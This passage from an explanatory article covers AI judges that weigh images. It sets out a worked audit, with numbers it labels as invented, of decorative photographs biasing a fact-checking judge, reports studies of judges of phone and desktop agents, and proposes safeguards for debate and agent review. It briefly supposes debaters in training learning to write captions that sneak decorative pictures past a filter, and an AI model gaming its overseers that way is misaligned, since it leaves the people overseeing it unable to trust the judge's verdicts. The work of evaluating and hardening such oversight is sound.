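On a larger set of 432 pairs, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a judge accepted the success and rejected the failure. GPT-5.4 did so for 32.2% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 8.8%. In a separate comparison on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 46.9% to 76.5% when it received the simulator's record of each scene instead of images, so part of the difficulty was reading the images. This is a best-case result for replacing images with text, because the simulator's record is complete and correct, while a model's description may not be.

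### An audit with 200 claims

The same principle can test whether decorative photographs push a fact-checking judge towards "true". The numbers below are invented.

An auditor applies the opposite-claim test to 100 pairs of claims, so 100 of the 200 claims are true. The two claims in each pair share one decorative photograph. The judge rules on each claim separately, four times, using a fresh context each time: with no image, with no image again to measure noise, with a blank image, and with the photograph.

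| Condition | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Changed to "true" | Changed to "false" | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 70 | 30 | – | – | 0.00 |
| No image, repeated | 70 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Blank image | 72 | 32 | 11 | 7 | −0.06 |
| Photograph | 78 | 38 | 26 | 10 | −0.23 |

The photographs changed 36 of the 200 verdicts (26 + 10), or 18%. The repeat changed 12, or 6%, so chance probably accounts for some of the 36.

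Of the 36 changes, 26 were towards "true". If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. (This treats the claims as independent, which opposite claims are not quite.) The ten changes towards "false" offset ten of those towards "true", and these 20 amount to instability. The other 16 are the directional bias, which raised the number of claims accepted from 100 (50%) to 116 (58%), when only 100 could be true.

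**Shift in c.** With photographs, the judge accepted 78% of true claims and 38% of false ones. On the standard bell curve, these shares correspond to 0.77 and −0.31, so:

c = −½ × (0.77 − 0.31) = −0.23

Without images, c was 0, so the photographs shifted it by 0.23 towards "true". Discrimination hardly changed (d' rose from 1.05 to 1.08), as expected for decorative photographs.

The blank image shifted c by only 0.06, and chance could easily produce its split of 11 to 7. Most of the photographs' effect therefore depends on what they show.

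An audit that tests 200 claims in four conditions requires 800 rulings, which costs little with most judges, but it can miss a small bias. The 95% confidence interval for the shift in c runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.40, and detecting an effect as small as the one in people would take several hundred more claims.

The auditor should also include photographs that do settle the matter, such as a dated picture of a barrier. Otherwise, a judge that ignored every image would get a perfect score.

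### Why judges of computer-using agents need the images

Discarding images is riskier when they record what an agent did. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. People had labelled each run a success or a failure. The study tested six ways of judging the runs, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

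With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. The most common cause was reliance on the last screenshot (12 cases). An agent might complete the task halfway through and then move to another screen, and the judge would miss the earlier success. In seven cases, the screenshots didn't show the change the agent had made.

Judges can also accept a screen that merely looks right. This caused eight of GPT-5-mini's 48 errors and 17 of the 78 errors made by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen judge was generally too lenient, and 71 of its errors were failed runs that it accepted. It often overlooked a condition in the task, such as a request for the nearest car park.

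*WindowsWorld* reports a similar problem on desktop computers. Its judge sometimes marked a step incomplete because the agent had reached the right state only briefly before minimising or switching the window.

More screenshots help up to a point. Judges that received 48 screenshots spread across the run were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than judges that received only the last one. With GPT-5-mini, using 48 screenshots took about 3,500 tokens (the units of text and image data that models process) per run instead of about 1,000. But when Wang and colleagues supplied 192 screenshots and shrank them to keep the total pixel count the same, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 86.7%.

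On the phone runs, the plain screenshot method reached 84.9% to 90.9%, while a method that relied mainly on text from the phone's own list of screen elements reached 79.0% to 88.2%. Nam and colleagues' web judge, by contrast, did much better with extracted text than with screenshots. The difference in tasks may explain why. The phone judges only had to decide whether a run had succeeded, while the web judge also had to check individual claims against small details on the screen, such as prices and badges, which can become unreadable when a screenshot is shrunk.

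### Choosing safeguards for debate and for agent review

In a debate about a shared image, a neutral model could describe the image before either side speaks, and the judge would read this description along with the arguments. Blind judges, which never see the image, would then no longer depend entirely on what the debaters say it shows. Either debater could still point out something the neutral description missed. Adding the description would take at least one extra model call per image, however long the debate lasted.

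When one side submits a picture, a separate model should filter it by deciding whether the judge needs it, so that the judge never sees a picture it has to disregard. Debaters in training might learn to write captions that make decorative pictures seem necessary, and a filter that is right about three-quarters of the time would probably let many of these through.

Reviewers of agents should rarely exclude screenshots, because any one of them may hold the only record of a success or a mistake. Extracting text from each screenshot works well for long runs and detailed claims, if the judge can check the original when a claim is about something visual. A few dozen readable screenshots may be enough to judge only whether the agent succeeded or failed.

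When a script can check the result directly, it is still better than an AI judge, at least for training. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a set of easy phone tasks. The agent's success rate was 54.6% when a script gave the rewards and 45.4% when their best AI judge did.

Nobody appears to have tested whether descriptions, rulings on necessity or separate accounts reduce a decorative photograph's effect on an AI judge. Developers could test this by repeating the 200-claim audit with each safeguard in place. An effective safeguard would lower the number of accepted claims from 116 towards 100, but still let the judge change its verdict when a photograph is real evidence.
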